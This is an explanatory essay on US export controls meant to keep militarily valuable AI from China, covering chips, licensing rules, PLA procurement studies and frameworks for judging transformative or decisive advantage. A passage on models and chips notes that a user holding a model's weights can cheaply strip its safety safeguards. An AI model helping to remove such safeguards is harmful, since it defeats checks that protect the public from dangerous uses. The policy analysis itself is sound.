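# How Much Military AI Advantage to Deny a Rival

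## What denying technology to a rival means and how it is done

Technology denial means keeping a technology from a rival, wholly or for a time, to limit what the rival can do with it. States do this mainly through export controls, which require a government licence to supply an item, or access to it, to certain foreign persons or places. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, BIS has used these controls to slow China's progress in artificial intelligence (AI).

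Nearly all AI is dual-use, so a government that denies it to a rival's army also denies it to the rival's hospitals and shops. How much civilian harm is worth accepting depends on what the army would have gained. A government has little reason to disrupt ordinary trade over a capability that would only improve existing forces incrementally, but it can reasonably accept more mistaken refusals, lost sales and harm to civilians to deny one that could fundamentally change the military balance. The government usually has to decide before anyone knows which kind of capability it is.

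Suppose a Chinese internet company asks to buy several thousand AI chips. It could use them to train software that recommends products on a shopping site, or to train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It could also rent them to an institute that builds software for picking out military targets in drone and satellite images. The chips are identical in every case, and the seller sees an order form, a company name and a delivery address. The seller can ask how the chips will be used, but the buyer may lie, and an honest buyer may change its plans a year later. A civilian name on the form is also less reassuring in China than it would be elsewhere, because China has a policy of military-civil fusion, which means moving technology between its civilian economy and its armed forces.

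People disagree about how much advanced chips add to military power. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China, a business magazine, in 2025 that commercial chip sales were no more of a threat than sales of jetliners or pickup trucks, which do not need the kind of export licence that chips do. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the same magazine that frontier AI would bring military and intelligence advantages that America should never give up. Nvidia's comparison works only if chips add about as much to an army as trucks do.

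### Why AI denial works through compute

An AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, its weights. To train a model, a developer runs examples through it and keeps adjusting the weights so that the output improves. The arithmetic is simple, but training a frontier model takes so much of it that developers spread the work over many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less arithmetic per answer, but the total across millions of users is also large, so a country that obtained a good model would still need chips to use it widely. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models.

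Chips are the main thing a government can withhold to keep AI from a rival. People move between countries, researchers publish their algorithms, and data is easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that only a few firms can make, with tools that even fewer can build. Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer, bases his argument in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* on this. He estimates that the United States holds roughly ten times as many advanced AI chips as China, and says that it and its partners, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, control virtually every critical step in making them.

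Regulators can also measure compute. The US measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that carries out 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000. The score doesn't reflect how the owner will use the chip, so controls on compute affect civilian users as well as the military. The same amount of compute can also produce different levels of capability. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose R1 model reportedly needed far less compute than American companies typically use.

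### Where a government can stop the supply

Chipmaking equipment is the furthest upstream target of denial. The most important equipment is the lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells machines that use it. Older deep ultraviolet machines print coarser patterns. Denying equipment takes effect slowly, but the effect lasts because a country without the tools cannot easily make the chips that others refuse to sell it. US controls also cover the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside an AI processor, and they restrict Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip plants.

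The United States cannot do this alone. ASML made 29% of its 2023 sales to customers in China, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, and the Dutch and Japanese governments were reluctant to join until they agreed to in January 2023. Chung points out that the controls still let China buy older immersion machines, a type of deep ultraviolet tool, as long as the buyer does not use them for advanced production. Some industry experts say those machines can make AI chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of them.

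The US government restricts sales by factories abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to goods made anywhere if their production relied on American technology. When the first Trump administration blacklisted Huawei in 2019, suppliers replied that their goods were not shipped from the United States and so were not US exports. So in 2020 the administration turned to the rule, which allowed it to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from selling to Huawei.

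Refusing to sell finished chips takes effect sooner. BIS set its first broad limits on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). But chips are small, valuable and easy to resell through a third country. In 2026, US authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that served Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, had diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

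A customer can also rent chips in another country. An engineer in Shenzhen, for example, can log in to a data centre in Malaysia and use its chips without importing them. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that US export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over the cloud, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In November 2026 BIS narrowed this gap with a rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

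Some people who want strict controls still support renting compute to China. Chung would lease China compute instead of selling it chips, because the owner of a rented chip can cut the customer off in a crisis, while a seller cannot do so once the chip is in China. This argument assumes that the owner knows who the customer is, which Chung's own examples give some reason to doubt. The Chinese company iFlytek and parts of Shenzhen University, which could not buy restricted chips, reportedly rented them from Amazon's cloud service through intermediaries.

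If a developer keeps a model's weights secret and serves the model over the internet, a government can also order the developer to shut out certain users. The United States did so on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW reported less than three weeks later that the order had been lifted. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no government order can recall the copies.

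### How a US licence works

BIS takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter checks what its item is, where it is going, who will receive it and for what purpose. Any of these can make a licence necessary. If so, the exporter applies, and BIS considers the item, the end use, the reliability of each party and whatever intelligence it has.

Exports that require a licence can still be approved, and the outcome depends a good deal on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its facts with no default answer. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).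 In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips of that class from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Its conditions include tests by an independent American laboratory and proof that US customers would not have to wait longer for their own orders.

BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval. A presumption of denial therefore prevents some exports by discouraging companies from applying.

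Controls also differ in what triggers them. A control by destination covers a whole country, so it is simple to apply but treats an online retailer the same way as the army. For advanced chips, the main category is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

An end-user control covers particular recipients. The best known is the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and other bodies that need a licence for goods they could otherwise buy freely. According to *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2023), BIS needs reasonable cause, based on "specific and articulable facts", to believe that a body has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The list does not affect civilian firms that have done nothing, but a listed company can trade through a new one, and Chung describes front companies appearing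 faster than officials can respond. BIS tried to fix this in September 2025 by extending the list to the affiliates of listed companies. It suspended that rule for a year from 10 November 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025), as part of a deal in which China suspended controls on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need.

For advanced chips, BIS also considers where a company has its headquarters. Since November 2023, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore has needed a licence much as its parent would. BIS restated this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The validated end-user programme lets approved recipients receive certain dual-use goods without a licence, though BIS removed three Chinese facilities from it at the end of 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026).

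An end-use control restricts exports based on their intended use, such as work on a supercomputer. This type of control comes closest to the aim of denial, but it is the hardest to enforce. For instance, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule on data centres applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. Export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, which makes enforcement slightly easier, but the seller in the example could not find out the buyer's purpose.

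BIS can also restrict sales by writing to one company instead of issuing a public rule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) allowed it to inform an exporter "individually by specific notice" that certain sales need a licence. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed" letter. The government keeps these letters private, and they often come before a wider public rule. In August 2022, officials told Nvidia that its A100 and H100 chips needed licences for China, some weeks before the October rule. A letter is quick and gives other buyers no warning to stock up.

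It also leaves outsiders unable to judge the reasons. The government published neither the June order to Anthropic nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act, which provides for such letters. A bill that Representative Michael McCaul introduced in April 2026 would end such letters after 60 days unless BIS published them or turned them into regulation, according to Congress.wiki's *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026).

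### Who decides

BIS issues the licence, but other departments have a say. The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* (2023) directs the president to rely on the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and on the director of national intelligence. Defense, State and Energy may review any application. If they disagree with BIS, the case can go to the Operating Committee for Export Policy, a body of officials named in the U.S. Code's *Review of interagency dispute resolution process*. The White House sets broad policy, and under Biden it did so largely through the National Security Council.

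The Commerce Department promotes American business as well as restricting some of it, and critics think the promotional role influences its licensing decisions. *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach* (2024) reports that a House committee's review urged licensing officials to act less as the "voice of business" and recommended majority voting in the Operating Committee. In a dispute over the 2023 chip rule, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, which the company had designed to fit under the 2022 limits, but the other agencies and the White House refused.

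In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, US exporters reported that licence reviews were taking longer and that they could see less of what was happening to their applications. The Wire China found in 2025 that BIS had lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export policy and licences, and that tens of thousands of applications were stuck. A backlog like that delays harmless exports as well as dangerous ones, before anyone has assessed the risk of either.

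Diplomacy also complicates export controls. According to Lotz's *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Treasury, State, the trade representative and the Department of War (the administration's name for Defense) had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. But a week later, Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

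The second Trump administration has also traded controls away. In May 2025 it restricted chip-design software in response to China's halt on rare earth exports, and in July it lifted the restriction after Beijing resumed some sales. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that the United States had until then consistently denied using controls as economic leverage. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI plan, went further, calling the military rationale "a nice lie". That seems too strong for the Biden years, when officials pushed the controls through against heavy commercial pressure. But a government willing to trade a control for minerals either thinks the technology will not transform the military balance or has decided to accept the risk that it will.

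In official US texts since September 2026, "Super Intelligence" has meant AI in general, regardless of how capable a system is. The press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), therefore concerns ordinary AI chips and servers.

### Main decisions, October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|
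| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer uses | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the chip limits and extends them to Chinese companies' facilities abroad | The Wire China |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made chipmaking equipment | The Wire China |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights | Morrison Foerster |
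| April 2025 | The Trump administration restricts certain companies' AI chips | Miller & Chevalier |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| August 2025 | The administration allows Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to go to China for a 15 percent cut | The Wire China |
| 10 November 2025 | BIS suspends its September rule on affiliates of listed companies for a year | Federal Register |
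| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China | Congressional Research Service |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS adopts case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese-headquartered companies need licences wherever they operate | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 12 June 2026 | The government orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models | Just Security |
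| 30 June 2026 | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions on Anthropic's models | DW |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS's remote-access rule takes effect and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

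## Which AI capabilities count as militarily valuable

Counting a capability as militarily relevant whenever armed forces could use it to prepare for, deter or fight a war would exclude almost nothing, because armies use nearly everything. Nvidia compared its chips with pickup trucks, and it was right that armies use both. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study of Chinese military purchasing by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers contracts for toilet seats and ball bearings as well as combat drones. A government deciding what to deny therefore has to ask how much a capability would add to what the rival's forces can already do, and whether they could get it elsewhere.

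An army can acquire AI capability in four forms. Weapons-specific AI is made only for weapons, such as software that helps a missile pick its target out of background clutter. The US government can designate such software as a defence article, which puts it under the separate law on arms exports. Dual-use applications do one job that both soldiers and civilians need, such as recognising vehicles in aerial photographs or predicting when an engine will fail. General-purpose models do many jobs, and their developers do not know in advance which ones a customer will choose. The fourth form is the inputs that the other three depend on: chips, the tools that make chips, data and skilled people.

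A ban on missile-guidance software affects missile makers and hardly anyone else. Controls closer to the inputs cover more military uses, but it is harder to tell what a particular sale is for.

### The tests in US law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 contains a general test and a narrower one for new technologies. The general test, in the U.S. Code, lets officials restrict items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US security. The phrase does not specify how large a contribution must be to count as significant. Officials may impose restrictions only to the extent necessary, and only after considering the effect on the American economy. Congress used almost the same words during the Cold War, in *Public Law 96-72* (1979).

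The narrower test concerns "emerging and foundational technologies". The relevant section, which FindLaw reproduces in full, requires the president to run a process across government to identify technologies of this kind that are "essential to the national security of the United States" and that certain existing categories of critical technology do not already cover. Officials must take three things into account:

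- how far foreign countries have developed the technology
- what a control would do to its development in the United States
- how well a control would limit its spread to other countries

The case for an export control can fail for any of three reasons. If a Chinese company already sells an equivalent product, refusing a licence costs an American firm a sale without denying the PLA (the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces) anything. Lost sales also leave less money for research, so a control can slow technological progress in the country that imposes it. And some things, such as published algorithms, are hard to stop from spreading.

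The Act gives these factors no weights and sets no passing score, so two officials could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to control a technology. But once the government has identified a technology, it must, with some exceptions, require a licence for exports to any country under a US arms embargo, including China. The secretary of state must also propose the control to the international export control groups. If a group has not adopted it after three years, which is a long time in AI, the responsible agency may decide whether to keep the control.

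One of those groups is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. According to the encyclopedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement*, its criteria also include whether members can write a clear and objective specification of the item. This criterion matters a good deal for AI because engineers can measure total processing performance, while "software that could help choose targets" describes much of what the computer vision industry makes.

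### Importance, externality and nationalization

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, start from a different problem. They want to know which goods and technologies need attention from the top of government because companies and individual military services will not manage them well enough alone. Their answer is a formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

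Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those making the decision. For example, a manufacturer that buys all its chips from one foreign supplier may save money, while the whole country bears the risk that the supplier will cut it off. Nationalization here means how far the externality favours one country over its rivals, not state ownership. Basic medical research has large benefits for people who did not pay for it, but it scores low on nationalization because those benefits spread around the world.

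Because the factors are multiplied, an asset that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. Ding and Dafoe give the example of the M240 machine gun, which is essential to infantry units but which most countries can easily make or buy. A brewing technique that takes years to master would be hard for rivals to copy, but national power does not depend on it. One low score also greatly reduces the overall score. On a scale from 0 to 1, an asset with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 comes to 0.081, which is less than the 0.125 for an asset that scores 0.5 on all three factors.

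Ding and Dafoe describe three ways externalities arise. Cumulative externalities arise when early leaders gain experience and scale that latecomers struggle to match, as with aircraft engines. Infrastructure externalities arise when assets such as railways or radar improve many other activities, so no single company or military service captures enough of the benefit to invest enough in them. Dependency externalities arise when an essential good has few suppliers and few substitutes. In the First World War, for example, the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives. Chips have produced all three kinds of externality.

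The formula identifies what a state should build up or protect, which is not quite the same as what it should deny a rival, but it can also be applied to denial. A supplier has leverage over a rival that depends on it, and a cumulative lead means that the rival cannot quickly develop the capability itself. The machine gun fails this test, as it would under the 2018 Act, because anyone can get one.

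Under both approaches, denial can also backfire. American firms held about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Cutting China off would exploit its dependency, but it could also shift sales to European and Japanese competitors and so erode the American firms' cumulative advantage. The main difference is that officials applying the Act can let a very large military benefit outweigh a poor score on another criterion, while in the formula a factor near zero keeps the result low however high the other factors are.

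### What China's armed forces want AI for

CSET's researchers started with 18,354 public equipment contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded between April and November 2020. They searched the titles for 14 terms such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm" and removed the false matches, which left 343 contracts, or 1.9 percent of the total. They sorted most of these into seven areas.

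| Area | Contracts | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% | Collision avoidance, communications for drone swarms |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% | Satellite image analysis, translation |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% | Fault diagnosis, automated ordering |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% | Filtering out jamming, tracking online opinion |
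| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% | War games, pilot training |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% | Mission planning, managing a unit after losses |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% | Detecting ships at sea |
| Other | 41 | 12% | |

These contract counts are a poor guide to military value. Chinese strategists expect AI to revolutionise command, yet only 15 contracts involve command, probably because the important projects are secret. Drones may lead the list partly because the PLA can buy them openly, and some of the "intelligent" ones may be ordinary remote-controlled aircraft. The contracts were also small, averaging $240,000 among those that listed a price.

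CSET estimated that the PLA spends at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military. The figure matches 1.9 percent of the PLA's equipment budget of about $86 billion. But 1.9 percent is AI's share of the number of contracts, not their value, and AI contracts tended to be cheap. Calling the estimate a minimum depends on CSET's belief that the expensive projects are classified or funded from research budgets.

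Later requests were more ambitious. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related calls for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Another was for a deepfake system that would use a library of video, audio, images and text collected in at least ten languages. Many concerned finding submarines and tracking satellites, where the United States has had an advantage. The targeting requests dealt mostly with finding, identifying and tracking targets, and less with choosing or firing a weapon.

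Most of these projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which ones produced anything the PLA adopted. They also did not count requests by use and largely left drones for later work, so nobody can compare their findings with the 2020 shares.

The PLA calls its adoption of AI "intelligentization". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes the integration of AI into operations as increasingly central to this effort. The war in Iran strengthened this view. According to Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, the newspaper PLA Daily saw the US-Israeli campaign as the first to use AI throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing the results, and urged the PLA to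 speed up.

General-purpose models have begun to enter this work. In *Red Lines*, an assessment for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) judges that leading Chinese models are good enough for selected tasks in intelligence analysis and planning but a poor fit for weapons. Large models need more power than a missile or small drone can carry, and answers from a distant data centre would arrive too late for a fast weapon, especially if the enemy is jamming the connection. Smaller models trained to imitate large ones could remove part of that obstacle. Remler calls the remaining limits engineering and bureaucratic problems, which seems right, though armies can take many years to solve those.

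The PLA's suppliers are also hard to identify. According to Remler, 70 percent of the organisations that won AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024 were non-traditional vendors that did not report state ownership. But CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* found that 11 of the 15 top winners were state-owned companies or defence-affiliated research institutions. The PLA seems to buy from a few large state suppliers and many smaller private ones. In the 2020 study, only 8 percent of suppliers appeared on US control or sanctions lists.

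### Five capabilities compared

*Drone autonomy* includes both a cheap quadcopter that avoids trees and a combat aircraft that flies its own missions. Both matter in war, but they differ in how hard they are to copy. Ding and Dafoe expect early leaders to keep their advantage mainly where autonomy is part of a complex weapon, because knowledge of how to fit the parts together stays inside the organisations that built it. China already has a large drone industry, and in 2020 a Chinese purchasing platform advertised a network gateway for more than 300 vehicles. An American control on drone software would therefore deny the PLA little.

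*Image analysis for targeting* is at least as useful and much easier to obtain. Chinese military researchers have reported more than 80 percent accuracy in recognising targets with published algorithms such as You Only Look Once. The Hangzhou company MizarVision reportedly used AI to track American carrier groups near Iran from satellite images, flight transponders and ship-tracking data, according to Asia Society's *China 5*. The software is widely available, but CSET found that the PLA struggled to get the radar signatures it needed to recognise certain targets, partly because it had so little combat experience. Guarding data would therefore do more to slow this capability than guarding code.

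*Logistics prediction* means forecasting which parts will break and where supplies will run short. PLA logistics officers hope it will let them keep smaller stockpiles. It is valuable because supply can decide a campaign, but it makes an existing system more efficient, and any large retailer needs much the same software. Ding and Dafoe group it with image recognition as an application where a lead is hard to keep, because both build on open civilian research.

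*Automated discovery of software flaws* is harder to classify because the same discovery can help an attacker break into a power grid or help a defender fix the flaw. The benefit stays with one country only while the finder keeps the flaw secret. Remler compared 2025 models on CyBench, a set of professional-level hacking exercises, and concluded that several Chinese models could handle common security tests but needed human guidance for complex attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 could do some of a mid-level operator's work alone. He expected Chinese systems to reach that level during 2026.

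He also argues that the size of the American lead is the wrong measure, because a Chinese model that can break into American infrastructure is dangerous even if an American model is better at it. This is a strong argument about attack, where the target's defences matter more than the attacker's rank, but it is weaker for defence, since a country whose models find flaws first can repair them first.

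A *general frontier model* can contribute to each of the other four. Anthropic's Claude models reportedly helped with targeting in Iran in 2026, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This is Ding and Dafoe's infrastructure pattern, which they consider the main reason AI is strategic. But rivals can benefit from these models too. According to *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*, a Reuters report carried by Aaj TV, researchers linked to the PLA have published dozens of papers on using Western models in military work. Sunny Cheung, an analyst who studied more than 60 of them, said the researchers were trying to transfer the models' reasoning into smaller systems that they could run themselves.

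The table rates each case on Ding and Dafoe's three factors and then on the three in the 2018 Act. The ratings are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could set several of them one step higher or lower.

| Capability | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Available in China | Harm to US development if controlled | Control likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone autonomy | High | Medium | High | High | Low | Low |
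| Image analysis for targeting | High | Low | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| Logistics prediction | Medium | Low | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| Discovery of software flaws | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| General frontier model | High | High | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |

If high counts as 1, medium as 0.5 and low as 0.1, the formula gives 0.5 for drone autonomy, flaw discovery and the frontier model, 0.01 for image analysis and 0.005 for logistics. The exact figures mean little, but the gap between the top three and the other two would remain under most changes to the scale. The Act's factors then separate drone autonomy from flaw discovery and the frontier model, because China can supply its own drones. Image analysis ranks near the bottom, although it is dangerous in the PLA's hands, because a control on the software would not keep the PLA from getting it.

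### Whether the criteria admit everything

A critic could argue that sorting AI capabilities by military value achieves little, because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and almost any advance in it contributes something to military potential. An official who wants to control a technology can always find a military use for it, and so can an industry that wants protection.

In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States had trouble defining which technologies were critical. Worried about Japan, the government and outside groups published dozens of lists. A national panel set up in 1990 to identify critical technologies gave no criteria and left the choice to 13 people from government and industry. The Commerce Department's figures for "high-tech" trade included scales and cash registers because they belonged to the same industry category as computers. When analysts counted high-tech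 products instead of whole industries, a $17 billion deficit for 1985 to 1988 became a $3.5 billion surplus.

Ding and Dafoe propose applying the criteria to narrower categories. In 1986 the United States treated machine tools as a single strategic industry and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and elsewhere. But many were standard products with plenty of suppliers, and Japan dominated only some kinds, such as grinders for ceramics. The limits also held back new European suppliers that were reducing the dependence on Japan. A narrower list would have served American security better.

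The same approach works for AI applications. Every case in the table has some military use, but logistics prediction still ranks far below flaw discovery on the criteria, and an official with limited staff and political capital can act on that ranking. The objection is therefore weaker than it seems, because the test can still rank applications usefully even if all of them pass it.

This argument has more force against models and chips, because nobody can split them up in the same way. Frontier models and flaw discovery score the same on Ding and Dafoe's factors largely because frontier models can find flaws. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Remler notes that a user who has the weights can cheaply remove even strong safeguards. A model that leaves the country can therefore still be put to its most dangerous use, even if the buyer's plans are harmless. The same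 is true of a chip that could train such a model.

Chips are still easier to control than anything in the table because they are scarce and measurable. This shows that a control could work, but it doesn't show that a particular shipment would help the PLA. Whether it would help depends partly on how many chips the buyer already has.

A ranking also does not establish a cutoff. Flaw discovery can rank above logistics even if it is unclear whether it would change the military balance or only improve on what hackers already do. Cold War officials called the first kind of advance revolutionary and the second evolutionary.

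## When an AI capability would be transformative or decisive

The distinction between revolutionary and evolutionary advances comes from the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report. The Board advises the Pentagon, and J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, led the task force, which included officials and managers from companies that made airframes, jet engines, instruments and chips. The task force recommended that the United States refuse to export any technology that would be a "revolutionary advance to the receiving nation". Officials "could" approve the export if the technology would be "only an evolutionary advance", but they did not have to.

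The task force used "evolutionary" to describe the small improvements that engineers make in the ordinary course of their work. A revolutionary advance starts from a different concept and can take a country to a level that years of small improvements might not reach. Whether a technology is revolutionary depends on who receives it. A process that American engineers thought routine could be revolutionary for a factory fifteen years behind them, and the task force warned that handing over many accumulated small improvements at once could have much the same effect as a single revolutionary advance.

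The purpose was to preserve lead time, the interval before the Soviet bloc or China could do what the United States already could. The task force considered lead time very easy to lose, because the leader has to discover each improvement itself while the follower can also learn from knowledge that spreads. When both countries were advancing along the same path, officials were to compare what the buyer would gain from the sale with what it would soon have achieved anyway. When the United States had made a breakthrough, they were to protect every key element of it. Breakthroughs seemed easier to protect, since few people understand them at first and their owners know what they are worth. But the rule relied on recognizing breakthroughs, and the task force accepted that nobody can predict them.

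### What became of the rule

Congress adopted a different part of the report. The task force had also argued that design and manufacturing know-how mattered more than finished products, and it named three kinds of export for the closest control: detailed manufacturing instructions, "keystone" production and test equipment, and products that came with extensive technical help. *The Critical Technologies Approach* (Fogleman and Viator, 1990) recounts that the Export Administration Act of 1979 repeated these almost word for word as the criteria for a new Militarily Critical Technologies List. The criteria did not include the distinction between revolutionary and evolutionary advances.

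Bucy proposed that the government tightly control a few crucial technologies and relax its controls on the rest. His critics suspected that this would benefit Texas Instruments. The government never relaxed those other controls. The classified list grew to more than 700 pages, with another 10,000 pages of supporting documentation, and reportedly included cigar-making machines. David Wilson, who co-chaired a working group of Pentagon and university representatives, told Congress in 1983 that the list seemed to be "a catalog of all technologies in the country today".

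Licensing officials were no more selective. A panel examined licence files for the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* (1987) and found little evidence that officials gave strategically important products more attention than unimportant ones. A US customs officer posted abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs". The panel also looked at a Pentagon study in which experts judged 79 of about 2,000 applications, roughly 4 percent, to be militarily important. The panel concluded that most of the benefit of export controls probably came from a narrow range of technologies. Bucy had therefore been right about where the danger lay, but the system built on his report could not concentrate on it.

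The Pentagon stopped updating the list in 2011. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress, and its *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) found that export officials at Commerce, State and Defense considered the list too broad and out of date, and asked their own experts instead of using it. The DoD Inspector General's *Assessment of the Department of Defense Militarily Critical Technologies Program* (2016) found that the programme still gave export control officials no reliable reference.

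Incentives were probably part of the trouble. An official who leaves something off a list may get the blame if it later turns up in a Soviet missile, while exporters bear the cost of an unnecessary entry. A threshold can counter the pressure to list too much only if it excludes most of what armies find useful.

### Incremental, transformative and decisive

Bucy's terms describe a technology relative to what the receiver already has. A government deciding how much harm to accept to deny a rival the technology also needs to know how it would change the military balance.

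An *incremental* capability helps existing forces do their present work somewhat better or more cheaply. Software that predicts engine failures is an example. A *transformative* capability lets a force do something that no number of its existing units could do, or makes something the enemy relied on useless. For example, if one country could track all of another's missile submarines all the time, those submarines would no longer guarantee retaliation. A *decisive* advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over a rival that resists with everything it has, including nuclear weapons.

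Nick Bostrom popularised the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means enough of a lead, in technology and otherwise, to achieve complete world domination. Oscar Delaney sets a slightly lower bar in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, where a state has a decisive advantage if it would have a negligible chance of failing to get its way against any adversary. He distinguishes this from an overwhelming advantage, which would let the state get its way at negligible cost to itself. A state might not use even a decisive advantage, because it could be certain to win a war and still lose several cities.

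Nuclear weapons were transformative, but they gave the United States a decisive advantage only briefly, if at all. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes how short the US lead was but still predicts that AI will change war more fundamentally than nuclear weapons did, because nuclear weapons mostly just deter, while AI can improve everything from logistics to autonomous weapons. But even a technology that reaches every unit of two armies can leave them as evenly matched as before if both adopt it at about the same time.

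The same caution applies to economic transformation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI experts. More than half of them saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. That would transform any economy, but it would change the military balance only if one side gained much more than its rival and, before the rival caught up, turned the gain into forces or the means of disabling the rival's forces.

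### Four premises for a decisive advantage

People who expect AI to be decisive rarely have a particular weapon in mind. Their argument is about speed, and it has four premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. A small lead in AI therefore grows.
3. The leader turns its lead into military power before the rival adapts.
4. Nuclear deterrence does not cancel the result.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gives the first premise an 80 percent chance, and each later one an 80 percent chance given that the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only about a 41 percent chance. A capability can be *transformative* under much weaker conditions. An AI system that found submarines would change the military balance even if AI research never sped up and the rival's land-based missiles still deterred an all-out attack.

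### Does AI speed up AI research?

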